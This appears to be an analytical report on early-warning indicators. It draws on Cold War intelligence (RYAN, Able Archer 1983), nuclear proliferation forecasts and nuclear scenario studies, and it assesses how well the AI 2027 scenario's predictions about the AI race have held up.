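East Germany's security ministry, the Stasi, told its minister in *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986) that it was covering 226 of its 292 indicators, or 77%, "though to varying degree". The gaps were in critical areas. Coverage of political and military leaders needed more work, and the Stasi had no reliable way to monitor the West's strategic nuclear forces. It had so far collected as many indicators as possible and had not yet decided which were most important.

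The Stasi's proposed additions to the list were odder still. It wanted to count both restrictions on travel between West Germany and West Berlin and increases in that travel as warning signs. It also wanted to count Western intelligence services strengthening their networks abroad, cutting back their activity, or keeping to their usual routine when the Stasi expected them to be busier.

Treating both increases and decreases in activity as warning signs is defensible if the observer knows what is normal. The Stasi set up a situation room partly because its officers could judge an unusual event only by comparing it with a continuous record of ordinary ones. Without that record, officers using its list of warning signs could have interpreted almost anything as a warning.

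*Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, analyses these documents at length. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, finds no sign that the KGB or the Stasi ranked or weighted the indicators, or decided how many would amount to a warning. RYAN thus had weights and thresholds only in its model, which measured the wrong thing, and not for the more relevant indicators in its catalogue.

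Fischer also thinks some signs came from imagining that the West would prepare for war as the Warsaw Pact would. Others may go back to 1941, since Fischer argues in *A Cold War Conundrum* that the memory of Hitler's surprise attack on the Soviet Union influenced the whole operation. Slaughtering cattle and filling warehouses made sense before a long war between mass armies. But the United States kept about a third of its strategic nuclear forces on permanent alert, so a real surprise attack might have produced few of the signs in the catalogue.

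### How collection rewarded alarm

In February 1983 Moscow told KGB offices in NATO countries to report on RYAN every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. According to the Board, the KGB had never before asked them for negative reports. This was potentially a good idea, because regular reports from quiet periods would have given analysts a baseline for recognising unusual activity.

RYAN's reports were unreliable because officers knew what Moscow wanted to hear. None of the political officers working on RYAN in London believed that an attack was imminent, and two complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. To satisfy Moscow's demand, the office still sent alarming reports about Western military preparations. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for Britain, called the result a vicious circle in which agents reported alarming information they doubted, and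 headquarters then became alarmed and asked for more.

If every office was responding to the same instructions, the twelfth report added little to the first, even though reports from a dozen capitals would look like independent confirmation to a reader in Moscow. American agencies unintentionally made matters worse. The FBI found that some had given double agents material that a Soviet reader could interpret as evidence of plans for a pre-emptive attack.

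Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, described RYAN as window dressing, in which officers regularly confirmed that some country would not be dropping nuclear bombs in the next few days. His account and the more alarming one may describe different years, since the surviving monthly reports run until April 1989, when relations with the West had been improving for years. A warning office with many employees is hard to close even when there is little to warn about, and the KGB had approved 300 posts for RYAN by July 1984.

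Anyone building an AI monitoring system could repeat both mistakes. If a ministry asks its embassies for evidence of secret AI projects and praises those that find some, it will receive more evidence whether or not there are more projects. One safeguard is to count the reports the ministry requested and the sites its staff inspected, as well as the suspicious things they found.

### The war scare of 1983

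From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the release of nuclear weapons. That year they used new procedures and pretended to take their forces from normal readiness through several stages of alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying dummy warheads.

US-Soviet relations were already very bad. In September Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, and American Pershing II missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. The Soviets calculated that these missiles could cut the warning time for a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes.

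The Board describes an unprecedented Soviet response to the exercise. Moscow told its agents in Western Europe to look for signs of an impending attack. The Soviet Union flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archers. Some air units suspended all other flights from 4 to 10 November, apparently to keep as many aircraft as possible available for combat. Crews moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them, and put aircraft on 30 minutes' notice around the clock.

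American officers saw only part of this at the time. They learned the full extent of the alert two weeks after the exercise ended. The break in flying seemed normal at first because it fell during a Soviet holiday. Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, recommended against raising American readiness in response. The Board calls this decision fortunate but ill-informed, because nobody had told the officers in charge that the Soviet Union might be afraid of an attack.

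In May and August 1984, American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The agencies thought Soviet talk of war was propaganda meant to stop the deployment of missiles in Europe and weaken Reagan. Their main evidence was that the Soviets had not put all their forces on alert or made other preparations for war.

That absence was weaker evidence than it looked. American analysts had not seen a force-wide Soviet alert since the Second World War, so they had little basis for expecting frightened leaders to order one. They also had not specified what defensive preparations would look like. They even assumed that units about which they had no information had not raised their readiness, though an analyst can learn from a missing sign only if somebody could have seen it.

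The agencies also judged that each Soviet action had its own sufficient explanation. Explaining indicators one by one makes it too easy to dismiss the whole list. Ten events may each be unremarkable, but if they are largely independent, the chance of all ten happening in the same few months is much lower than the chance of any one. The KGB made the opposite error when it treated ordinary events as signs of a plot.

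Some Americans found Soviet fear of an American nuclear strike hard to take seriously because they knew it was groundless. Robert McFarlane, then Reagan's national security adviser, doubted that Soviet leaders could really expect a strike, since he knew the idea was preposterous. But Soviet leaders lacked his information and would act on what they believed.

Historians still disagree about how dangerous the war scare was. The Board concluded in 1990 that Soviet fear was genuine and that the United States might have inadvertently put relations with the Soviet Union on "a hair trigger". It thought at least some Soviet forces had been preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike, but found the depth of Soviet concern difficult to gauge. The National Security Archive (2015), a research organisation that fought for 12 years to have the Board's review released, regards the review as proof that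 the war scare was real.

Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, rejects the idea that Able Archer nearly led to war. Drawing on Eastern-bloc archives, Miles argues that RYAN was nowhere near operational during the exercise and that Warsaw Pact observers were not especially worried. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, reviews the Stasi documents and also thinks RYAN probably did not play a central role in the crisis.

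The East German documents give this view considerable support. On 7 November 1983, the day Able Archer began, a Stasi report recorded the KGB's head of foreign intelligence as saying that work on RYAN was continuing but there were no central decisions yet. The KGB created its special division for RYAN only the following July, and the Stasi did not begin systematic collection until 1985. Soviet leaders were also calmer in private than in public. Andropov told the head of the Stasi in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but not willing to start one.

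Much of the dispute comes from people arguing about different claims. There is good evidence that Soviet forces took unusual precautions, since American intelligence detected some of them directly. Secret speeches and instructions, along with defectors' accounts, provide reasonable evidence that some Soviet leaders feared an attack at some point in the early 1980s. The evidence that they came close to launching their own is much weaker. RYAN may have increased that fear without triggering the November alert.

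American intelligence also changed its assessment in 1988, accepting that Soviet fears had been real, but a more widely read estimate that December repeated the old doubts. If experts with access to defectors and archives cannot agree after decades on what a set of indicators meant, it is difficult to say how often those indicators are accurate. Anyone calculating a false-alarm rate for AI indicators will have the same problem whenever the truth about a suspected project stays secret.

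The Board disagreed with many of the analysts' 1984 conclusions, but it objected more to their method. The analysts had settled on one explanation and dismissed evidence that did not fit it. The Board wanted them to list each plausible explanation, give it a rough probability, and assess the risk of wrongly rejecting it. Analysts in 1984 could reasonably have thought propaganda was the most likely explanation. But if the fear was real and the United States ignored it, a provocative exercise could have started a war, so it made sense to be careful with exercises either way.

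### Forecasting who would build the bomb

Forecasts of nuclear proliferation are a closer parallel to early warning about the spread of AI than warnings of attack are, because they extend years ahead rather than days or months.

The best-known forecast is President Kennedy's. In 1963, when four countries had the bomb, he feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. In fact there were six or seven, depending on whether one counts India, which had tested a device but not yet built an arsenal. Today there are nine. Moeed Yusuf's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009), a Brookings Institution study, reviews decades of such forecasts and finds that most overestimated how fast the bomb would spread.

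Forecasters commonly made the mistake of inferring intent from capability. As reactors and engineers multiplied, more countries could have built a bomb, and forecasters tended to assume that many would. Sweden, for example, had the expertise and did serious research on a weapon before abandoning the effort.

Forecasters have also missed real programmes or misjudged their speed. Shortly before the first Soviet test in August 1949, American intelligence thought mid-1953 was the most probable date. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount's *Misestimation* (2014) finds that American analysts overestimated the progress of some foreign nuclear programmes and underestimated that of others. Trying to correct the estimates by assuming that every programme is slower than it looks would make the underestimates worse.

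*The Limits of Prediction* (Bobby W., 2019), an essay by a CIA analyst, gives a general reason for such errors. Analysts are good at extending trends over short periods, but poor at predicting breaks in a trend and worse at predicting when a break will come. A panel that Casey set up in 1983 studied earlier failures and found that analysts had often committed to a single outcome, usually that things would carry on as before.

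Researchers have tried to explain nuclear proliferation with statistical models that use variables such as a country's wealth, industrial capacity, rivalries and alliances. Mark Bell tests these explanations in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016). One of his tests fits a model to part of the historical data and checks its predictions against the rest, which is a better guide to forecasting than how well the model fits the data used to build it. He found that few of the standard variables were robust and that the models had limited predictive power.

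Countries build nuclear weapons so rarely that even a much better model would give mostly false warnings. Ten countries have built them since 1945, in more than 10,000 country-years (one country observed for one year). If a model flagged nine of the ten in the year they succeeded, and wrongly flagged only 5% of the other country-years, it would give nine correct warnings and more than 500 false ones.

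Some of those 500 would be less wrong than they look, because a warning three years before a bomb could be extremely useful. Forecasters should therefore state in advance what period each warning covers, since a forecast that a country will build a bomb "eventually" can never be proved wrong.

With so few cases, a pattern can also easily fit all of them by accident. Forecasters of AI proliferation have more events to study if they predict when a second developer will match a given test score than if they predict when a state will seize control of a frontier company, which has hardly any precedents.

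### When the target hides

The states that analysts most want to watch have the strongest reasons to conceal what they are doing, and using an indicator can make it useless by showing them what to hide. In 1995 American satellites detected preparations for a nuclear test in India, and American diplomats confronted the Indian government with the evidence. India did not test that year, but the confrontation showed Indian officials what the satellites could see. Before testing in May 1998, India did much of the work at night and disguised the rest, and American intelligence missed it.

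Concealment can also distort analysts' reasoning. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a much larger nuclear programme than American intelligence had thought. In 2002 most American agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. They had little direct evidence, but Iraq had hidden its work from them before, so they expected evidence to be scarce. Most of them also thought that aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were for enriching uranium. After the invasion, investigators found no active programme and concluded that the tubes had been for rockets.

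After 1991, it was reasonable to give less weight to missing evidence. The mistake was to explain every failed search as concealment, so that finding nothing could no longer lower the estimate. The KGB's advice about museum repairs carried the same danger. Before they start looking, analysts should decide what they would expect to find if there were no secret programme, and how many failed searches would change their minds.

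### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning may also turn out false because someone acted on it. Kennedy's forecast explicitly described what might happen if efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons failed. Five years later, countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most of the world has now promised under it not to acquire nuclear weapons. Judged only by the outcome, the warning about India's 1995 test would count as a false alarm because the test was cancelled. This is a good reason to share Ikani's doubts about sorting every warning into success or failure.

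This defence is sometimes right, but it is also convenient. A KGB officer could have argued that RYAN's vigilance had deterred an American attack, and the absence of an attack would not have disproved the claim.

Independent evidence can distinguish interventions that stopped a real weapons programme from those that did not. Taiwan had a secret nuclear weapons programme, and one of its senior scientists, Chang Hsien-yi, had been informing the CIA about it. In 1988 the United States used that information to force Taiwan to shut the programme down. The 2003 intervention in Iraq, by contrast, had no active programme to stop.

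Such evidence is much easier to collect at the time than decades later. Whoever issues a warning about AI should record what they expect to happen if nobody acts, and by what date, and then record which government or company acts on the warning.

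## How nuclear scenario studies choose and test indicators

Some nuclear analysts use scenarios because there are so few real cases to learn from. They describe several ways the world might develop, list events that would suggest which one is happening, and ask experts how likely those events are.

In *Future-Proofing U.S. Nuclear Policy*, written for the think tank New America, Nelson and Kvaratskhelia (2026) applied this method to a single weapon, the SLCM-N, a nuclear cruise missile for American attack submarines. The first Trump administration proposed it in 2018, the Biden administration cancelled it in 2022, and Congress revived it in 2023 with a target date of 2034. Supporters think it would deter Russia and China from using a few small nuclear weapons in a regional war. Critics fear that an enemy could not tell it from a conventional cruise missile and would assume that any incoming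 missile was nuclear. Since the missile will not be ready until about the mid-2030s, its effects depend on what the world is like by then.

### From interviews to four futures

Nelson and Kvaratskhelia began by interviewing 18 senior nuclear experts, using a common list of about 50 questions. They scored the answers on 19 variables, such as how worried the expert was about an arms race, and grouped experts with similar scores. They expected two camps, for and against the missile, but also found a third that thought its value depended on circumstances.

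The camps mostly agreed about the facts, such as the growth of China's arsenal, but disagreed about how crises unfold. Supporters thought an enemy would be more cautious if it did not know whether a submarine carried nuclear weapons, while critics thought it would be more likely to shoot first. This is a problem for anyone designing indicators, because two experts can see the same event and revise their views in opposite directions.

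The interviewers also asked the experts to imagine a future in which the missile had the opposite effect to the one they expected. Supporters generally found this far-fetched. The other two camps were more willing to consider it and less confident in their views.

Next, participants in a scenario exercise listed political, technological and military factors that might matter by the 2030s. They rated how uncertain each factor was and how much it would affect the missile's value and risks. Both ratings matter because a factor that is certain will be the same in every future, and one with little impact won't make the futures differ in any useful way. The researchers removed overlapping factors and favoured those that had most divided the experts in the interviews.

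Two factors, or drivers, remained. One was whether technology for finding, tracking and striking targets would change steadily or disruptively. The other was whether allies and adversaries would see American nuclear forces as defensive or offensive. Crossing the two gave four futures:

| | Others see US forces as defensive | Others see US forces as offensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Steady technological change** | Managed Deterrence: the missile adds little | Assertive Stability: it helps before a war but makes escalation likelier during one |
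| **Disruptive technological change** | Adaptive Deterrence: it is a useful hedge in narrow conditions | Technological Coercion: it is mostly destabilising |

This two-by-two method is popular because it is quick, produces memorable results, and makes participants consider futures besides the one they expect. But it allows only two variables with two values each, and scenario writers have to invent everything else about each world.

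### Fifteen questions about 2035

The researchers then wrote 15 questions about developments by 2035 and asked experts for probabilities. Most of the questions are precise. The one about a Chinese attack on Taiwan, for example, counts an armed attempt to seize territory but not a blockade or a cyberattack. Another applies only if the United States cancels the missile. These events would be much easier to watch for than museum closures, one of the KGB's indicators.

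Nelson and Kvaratskhelia sorted the indicators into three types:

| Type | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | What military forces can do | China has over 1,000 strategic warheads; adversaries can reliably track US submarines; US defences can stop a small missile attack |
| Posture or doctrinal | Official policy, testing and deployments | Russia cites US sea-based nuclear weapons when revising its doctrine; the United States tests a nuclear device; the new missile enters service |
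| Political or behavioural | How states treat each other | China threatens nuclear use over Taiwan; China drops its promise not to use nuclear weapons first; the United States leaves NATO |

They weighted each indicator separately for each future, using two criteria. Necessity is whether the future requires the development in order to make sense. Constraint power is how far the development would limit states' choices by changing whether their forces could survive an attack, how much warning they would get, or how well they could control escalation. The weight was the higher of the two scores:

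weight = max(necessity, constraint power)

This ensures that an important development counts even if it meets only one criterion. The trouble is that the two scores support different conclusions. If a future cannot exist without a certain development, it cannot be more probable than that development:

P(future) ≤ P(indicator)

If experts give a necessary development a 5% chance, the future that needs it has at most a 5% chance. Constraint power sets no such limit, because a development could transform military planning and still be equally likely in all four futures. Combining the scores for necessity and constraint power into a single weight makes it unclear whether a low forecast rules a future out or only makes it less dramatic.

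The weights were ordinal, so they ranked indicators by importance without measuring how much more important one was than another. Nelson and Kvaratskhelia therefore did not multiply them by the probabilities. They looked at whether the heavily weighted indicators were likely, and whether the likely ones clustered around a particular future. That is the right way to treat ordinal weights, but it relies heavily on the analyst's judgement of whether there is a pattern.

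### One indicator worked through

One question is whether China will have more than 1,000 strategic nuclear warheads by the end of 2035. The experts agreed more about Chinese nuclear expansion than about anything else. Outside forecasts also point to expansion. The Pentagon expects China to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, and the 101 forecasters in Metaculus' *Will China reach 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030?* give that a 70% chance.

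The expected growth of China's nuclear arsenal is a structural indicator. Its constraint power is presumably high, because a larger arsenal is harder to destroy in a first strike and gives American planners a second large rival to deter. Nelson and Kvaratskhelia treat this growth as evidence against Managed Deterrence, which depends on limited competition, and for Adaptive Deterrence, in which states adjust to the loss of old certainties.

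Intelligence analysts have a standard check for such indicators, which Heuer and Pherson describe in their handbook *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*. Analysts put the indicators in rows and the possible futures in columns, then estimate how likely each indicator is in each future. They discard any indicator that is about equally likely in every future.

China's nuclear expansion does rather badly on this check. The study describes adversaries enlarging their arsenals in both disruptive futures and mentions the possibility in Assertive Stability. Even in Managed Deterrence, China could keep building warheads with technology it already has.

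Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that each future starts with a probability of 25%, and compare the warhead count with an explicit Chinese threat to use nuclear weapons over Taiwan:

| | Managed Deterrence | Assertive Stability | Adaptive Deterrence | Technological Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that China passes 1,000 warheads in this future | 70% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
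| Probability of this future if China does | 21% | 25% | 26% | 28% |
| Chance of an explicit nuclear threat in this future | 2% | 10% | 4% | 30% |
| Probability of this future if China makes one | 4% | 22% | 9% | 65% |

China exceeding 1,000 warheads would hardly change anyone's view of how likely each scenario is, because everyone expected it in all of them. A nuclear threat is much less likely but would be far more informative. The warhead indicator would be useful mainly if China stayed at or below 1,000, which would raise the probability of Managed Deterrence from 25% to 50%.

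Even this indicator may be hard to settle. The question relies on a database kept by the Federation of American Scientists. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026), the Federation's analysts cannot reproduce the Pentagon's estimate of China's arsenal without assuming that a significant number of its new missile silos have warheads assigned to them. The answer in 2035 could depend on what the analysts assume about silos they cannot see inside. Official forecasts are not stable either. The Pentagon once projected about 1,500 warheads by 2035 but has left that figure out of its last three reports.

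### What the forecasts favoured

Nelson and Kvaratskhelia found that the forecasts most strongly supported Adaptive Deterrence. Assertive Stability came second, but its support was fragile. Managed Deterrence looked increasingly implausible, because experts expected Chinese expansion and thought that submarines might become easier to find and missile defences more effective. Technological Coercion would need several developments that experts considered unlikely, such as nuclear threats and the collapse of alliances. For each future, they stated what would change their assessment, which more forecasters should do.

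I̶t is not clear that any other result was possible.

Forecasters usually give high probabilities to trends already under way and low ones to dramatic breaks, such as the United States leaving NATO. In the forecasting stage, the researchers described Adaptive Deterrence as structural disruption without geopolitical rupture. It therefore continues existing trends without a dramatic break, and forecasters in most decades would rate such a future the most likely.

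The description of the second driver had also shifted. In the researchers' grid, it was how others see American forces, but none of the 15 questions covers this directly. The researchers relied instead on signs such as the absence of nuclear threats. An adversary could easily see American forces as offensive and respond by quietly building more missiles instead of making threats.

The evidence for disruption also has weaknesses. In 2035, the same experts will be surveyed again, and a majority of those who reply will settle the questions about tracking submarines and stopping missiles. Forecasters are therefore partly predicting their own future opinions, and the result could depend on who replies. Two other questions are the same (whether South Korea or Japan will get a nuclear weapon), so low forecasts on both are one piece of evidence.

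The two top-ranked futures sit diagonally opposite each other on the grid, and Nelson and Kvaratskhelia infer that the drivers are not independent. When technology changes steadily, leaders feel they understand the risks and can be assertive, whereas disruption makes them cautious. This is plausible, but the ranking is weak evidence for it. Two of the six possible pairs of futures are diagonal, so a random ranking would put a diagonal pair on top a third of the time. If the drivers are linked in this way, two of the four boxes describe unlikely worlds, and an indicator for one driver is also evidence about the other.

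The groups exploring the futures did not always test them rigorously. The Adaptive Deterrence group quickly decided that the missile would be stabilising in peace, crisis and war, and barely considered how allies or adversaries might see it differently, so the researchers had to supply an alternative themselves. The Assertive Stability group judged its own future the most plausible of the four. Some members of the Technological Coercion group proposed a variant in which many countries saw American forces as restrained, which by the grid's definitions belongs under Adaptive Deterrence.

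Discussion may also have made nuclear war seem more likely. Early in the exercise, experts rated nuclear use by 2035 as highly uncertain, but they gradually came to treat limited use as more likely than not. Open Nuclear Network (2026), an organisation that studies nuclear risk, puts the baseline risk of nuclear conflict at 1.3%. The gap is very large, though the two judgements may cover different events and periods.

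A more practical problem is that many of the questions cannot resolve as "no" until the end of 2035. The missile is supposed to be ready in 2034, and a government deciding how many to build needs answers well before then. Nelson and Kvaratskhelia suggest asking the same experts again at intervals. This would show how their beliefs change, but not whether they are right. Some of the forecasts may already need revising, since the experts judged NATO to be durable before the recent tensions over Greenland and the end of New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals.

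### Other ways to choose the drivers

Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons, also used a two-by-two grid set in 2035 but chose its axes differently. *Nuclear Security Futures Scenarios* (Keller, Warren and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team reviewed the literature, interviewed experts and listed critical uncertainties, including public trust in government, the strength of the taboo on nuclear use and American engagement abroad. The team then built several grids from different pairs of these uncertainties and compared the scenarios each grid produced.

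They wanted scenarios that challenged conventional wisdom, differed from each other, could happen, balanced good and bad news, and were relevant to Sandia's work. They chose as axes how far nuclear weapons had spread and how much confidence there was in international agreements and institutions.

Trying several grids is useful because it shows how much the futures depend on the choice of axes. Nelson and Kvaratskhelia chose the drivers that best explained why experts disagreed about one missile, while Keller and colleagues chose the drivers that produced the most useful set of stories. Neither approach guarantees good indicators. Sandia's first axis is relatively easy to observe because analysts can count nuclear-armed states, but it is a lagging indicator for a proliferation analyst.

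Sandia's axes are probably not independent either, since countries that lose faith in treaties have more reason to build weapons. Its "Crisis-Induced Cooperation" scenario shows how the spread of weapons can also affect support for treaties. Many countries have nuclear weapons, an accidental explosion destroys the city of Jammu, and the shock leads governments to start negotiating disarmament. An observer who treated the accident only as a sign of worsening conditions would miss the move toward cooperation.

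Krepinevich's *Lighting the Path Ahead* assumes that China, Russia and the United States will become three comparable nuclear powers and that American public finances will get much worse. It then follows branches from those assumptions instead of using a grid. In one branch, a crisis in 2041 leads Pakistan to mobilise its nuclear forces. India then strikes first in one scenario. In another, it mobilises too, which sets off a race among the three larger powers.

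Branches make it easier to find indicators, because each fork is an event to watch for. But no branch tests the starting assumptions. Krepinevich expected New START's limits to last until the mid-2030s, either as a treaty or in practice. The treaty has already ended, so the limits now depend on voluntary restraint.

*Nuclear Futures for a Better Tomorrow* (Goy, Nava and Rau, 2026) departs further from the scenario grid. It identifies 16 drivers for nuclear power in 2050 but builds its scenarios on four standard patterns that futurists apply to any subject: growth, collapse, discipline and transformation. This guarantees varied scenarios, but because the patterns aren't specific to nuclear power, they give little guidance on which nuclear developments to watch.

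### Ladders and question clusters

An older approach puts events in order. *On Escalation* (1965), by the American strategist Herman Kahn, describes a ladder of 44 rungs from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war, grouped into stages separated by thresholds such as the first use of a nuclear weapon. An observer can use a ladder to judge how far a crisis has gone and what might come next, which a grid of four futures does not show.

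The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) assigned probabilities to steps on a shorter escalation ladder. At three workshops in 2024, 36 experts considered imaginary crises in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. The experts estimated the chance of moving from each threshold to the next: 100 more deaths, an adversary's nuclear alert, its use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on a US state. They could also estimate the chance of skipping a threshold.

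If a crisis climbs one step at a time, moderate disagreements about the chance of each step compound into a large disagreement about the chance of reaching the top. With five steps, someone who gives each a 50% chance gets about a 3% chance of reaching the top, while someone who gives each a 30% chance gets about 0.2%, roughly 13 times less.

The researchers did find extraordinary disagreement among the experts, some of it about the order of the rungs. The experts could not agree whether a nuclear alert would come before or after the 100 deaths, so an alert might be the first rung for one expert and the second for another. They also thought of many reasons for an alert, including coercion, protecting weapons from attack, impressing people at home and practice, so an alert might not mean that the adversary intended to escalate further.

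The Carnegie workshops had one clear advantage over New America's groups, which was that participants could share knowledge without simply following the most confident person in the room. They wrote down their initial estimates privately before discussing each threshold in the first scenario, and they never announced their numbers during the discussion.

In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2021), Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining scenarios with probability forecasts. To avoid a long wait to see which scenario occurs, they use question clusters, which are sets of short-term questions whose answers together suggest which future is emerging. Scoblic also advised Nelson and Kvaratskhelia on forecasting methods.

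To forecast what experts will think about submarine tracking in 2035, a forecaster could start with short-term questions, such as whether China will install a new seabed sensor network within two years, whether the US Navy will request more money to make submarines quieter, and whether it will change its patrols. Each answer would be weak evidence alone, since navies have many reasons to spend money. But the answers would arrive early enough to influence decisions, and would show which forecasters are worth listening to. Nobody can check how well the short-term answers predict the distant future until that future arrives.

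Researchers can also choose questions by how much the answers would change a forecast. Open Nuclear Network (2024) asked experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, to estimate this. The median participant thought a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, and the median expert gave such a conflict a 5% chance. The median expert thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would only double the risk, but gave it a 25% chance by 2030.

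These figures can also be used to estimate the risk if each conflict does not happen. Let R be the present risk of catastrophe. If a Russia–NATO conflict has a 5% chance and would raise the risk to 3R, the risk without one is (1 − 0.05 × 3)R / 0.95, or about 0.89R. The same calculation for Taiwan gives (1 − 0.25 × 2)R / 0.75, or about 0.67R. The Taiwan question is therefore more useful in years without conflict, since peace there would lower the estimated risk by about a third, compared with about a tenth for Russia–NATO. This is only a rough guide, because it treats median answers as if they all came from one consistent person.

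The same approach can show that a well-known indicator matters less than expected. In Open Nuclear Network's *US-China Nuclear Escalation Risk*, forecasters estimated that the chance of American nuclear deployments would rise to 8.6% if China abandoned its no-first-use promise or either country resumed nuclear testing. But they expected these changes to affect the chance of nuclear use less than an acute crisis would.

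### Whether structured techniques improve accuracy

Researchers have properly tested few of the many structured techniques that intelligence agencies teach. One they have tested is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which is closely related to the indicator check. In this technique, analysts list possible explanations along the top of a table and evidence down the side, and judge how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation.

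*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned this technique with colleagues who used no particular method. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate. The error fell by 61% when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts.

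Collins's *Better forecasting* describes an experiment in a four-year forecasting tournament in which participants received less than an hour of training a year, in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The probability training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% over no training, and it helped more than the scenario training. But the tournament's questions usually resolved within months, so the result may not carry over to forecasts for 2035.

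Scenarios can make forecasts worse. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock asked experts to imagine in detail how the futures of Canada and Japan might unfold. Each story made its own outcome seem more likely, and the experts' probabilities added up to well over 100%. Something similar may have happened in the New America groups. Scenarios can still suggest possibilities that nobody had considered, but this bias is a good reason to collect probabilities separately and check that they add up to 100%.

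None of these experiments tested weighting by necessity and constraint power, and few studies have followed forecasts for a decade or more. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* is an exception. It examines forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The paper also rescores the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Because the New America experts answered only 15 questions, a single surprise before 2035 could likewise change which of them seem accurate.

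## AI scenarios, crisis games and expert forecasts

AI forecasters often find out within a year or two whether they were right, while nuclear forecasters may wait decades. AI scenarios therefore already have a short track record.

### What AI 2027 predicted about who holds AI

*AI 2027*, the best-known AI scenario, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, almost month by month. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) based it on trends in compute and test scores, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to match human experts in general, though their median dates were somewhat later. They considered the scenario much better grounded through 2026 than afterwards, because AI then speeds up AI research and trends become hard to extrapolate.

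The AI Futures Project has since graded its scenario twice. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August the organisation put it at 70% to 90%. The estimate depends a lot on the averaging method. In February the mean over 15 individual predictions was 75%, but seven of them were about compute, so the graders averaged by category instead.

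Those percentages mostly concern capability, money and compute. The predictions about the configuration are more relevant to early warning, and their results were mixed:

| Date in the story | Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Other companies are 3 to 9 months behind the leader | The top American companies were 0 to 2 months apart |
| Mid-2026 | The best Chinese company is about 6 months behind | About 7 months |
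| Mid-2026 | China has about 12% of the world's AI compute | Still a reasonable estimate, but uncertain |
| Mid-2026 | China starts merging its AI companies and sends most new chips to one site | No sign of it |
| Mid-2026 | The leader can keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff, but not states | Doubtful, because companies cannot yet secure themselves against their own AI agents |
| January 2027 | The leader withholds its best model from the public | Something similar happened in April 2026 |
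| February 2027 | Chinese spies steal the leader's weights, and the United States retaliates with cyberattacks | Not yet due |

The scenario's forecast of the Chinese lag was good, but its forecast of the American lead was wrong. A company nine months ahead could be the only one with a dangerous capability for most of a year, while a one-month lead would give it almost no time before others caught up. Anyone who relied on the scenario's estimate of the lead would therefore have prepared for the wrong situation. A reader of the February grading also objected that no company is clearly in front any more, since each is ahead in different areas. If so, the lead would have to be measured separately for each kind of capability.

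The graders judged that China had not centralised its AI industry, reasoning that they would probably have heard about it by now. This inference is reasonable for the more visible parts of the prediction, such as moving researchers and most new chips to a single site, but weaker for an order to share research secrets, which companies could obey for months without outsiders noticing.

Anthropic's decision to limit its Mythos Preview model to about 40 organisations is the closest match to OpenBrain's decision to withhold its model in *AI 2027*. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by forecasters who had been more cautious than the scenario, treats it as one of several unnerving parallels. But OpenBrain kept its model mainly to speed up its own research, which suggests that a leader is trying to pull away. Anthropic shared its model with companies that would use it to fix software, which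 suggests that it is giving defenders a head start. An indicator defined only as "a company withholds its best model" would count both cases.

The events also came in a different order. In the story, China centralises its industry before the American company withholds a model. In reality, a model was withheld about nine months earlier than in the story, and China has still not centralised its industry. Analysts should therefore be careful about treating a scenario as a sequence in which each event leads to the next.

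FutureSearch acknowledges that it is hard to score a story for accuracy, and one of its own comparisons shows why. In the scenario, individual "AI safety sympathizers" lose their jobs or influence inside OpenBrain. FutureSearch compares this with the Pentagon's decision to designate Anthropic, an entire company, a supply-chain risk. The two events do resemble each other, but only loosely, and a reader can easily find many matches that loose.

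The *AI 2027 tracker* (2026), an outside project, reduces this problem by following 53 separate predictions. In April 2026 it listed 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, which is 61% of the 44 that could be tested. Many of these predictions might also have come true in a future that stayed safe, so the percentage doesn't measure how well any of them distinguishes a dangerous future from a safe one.

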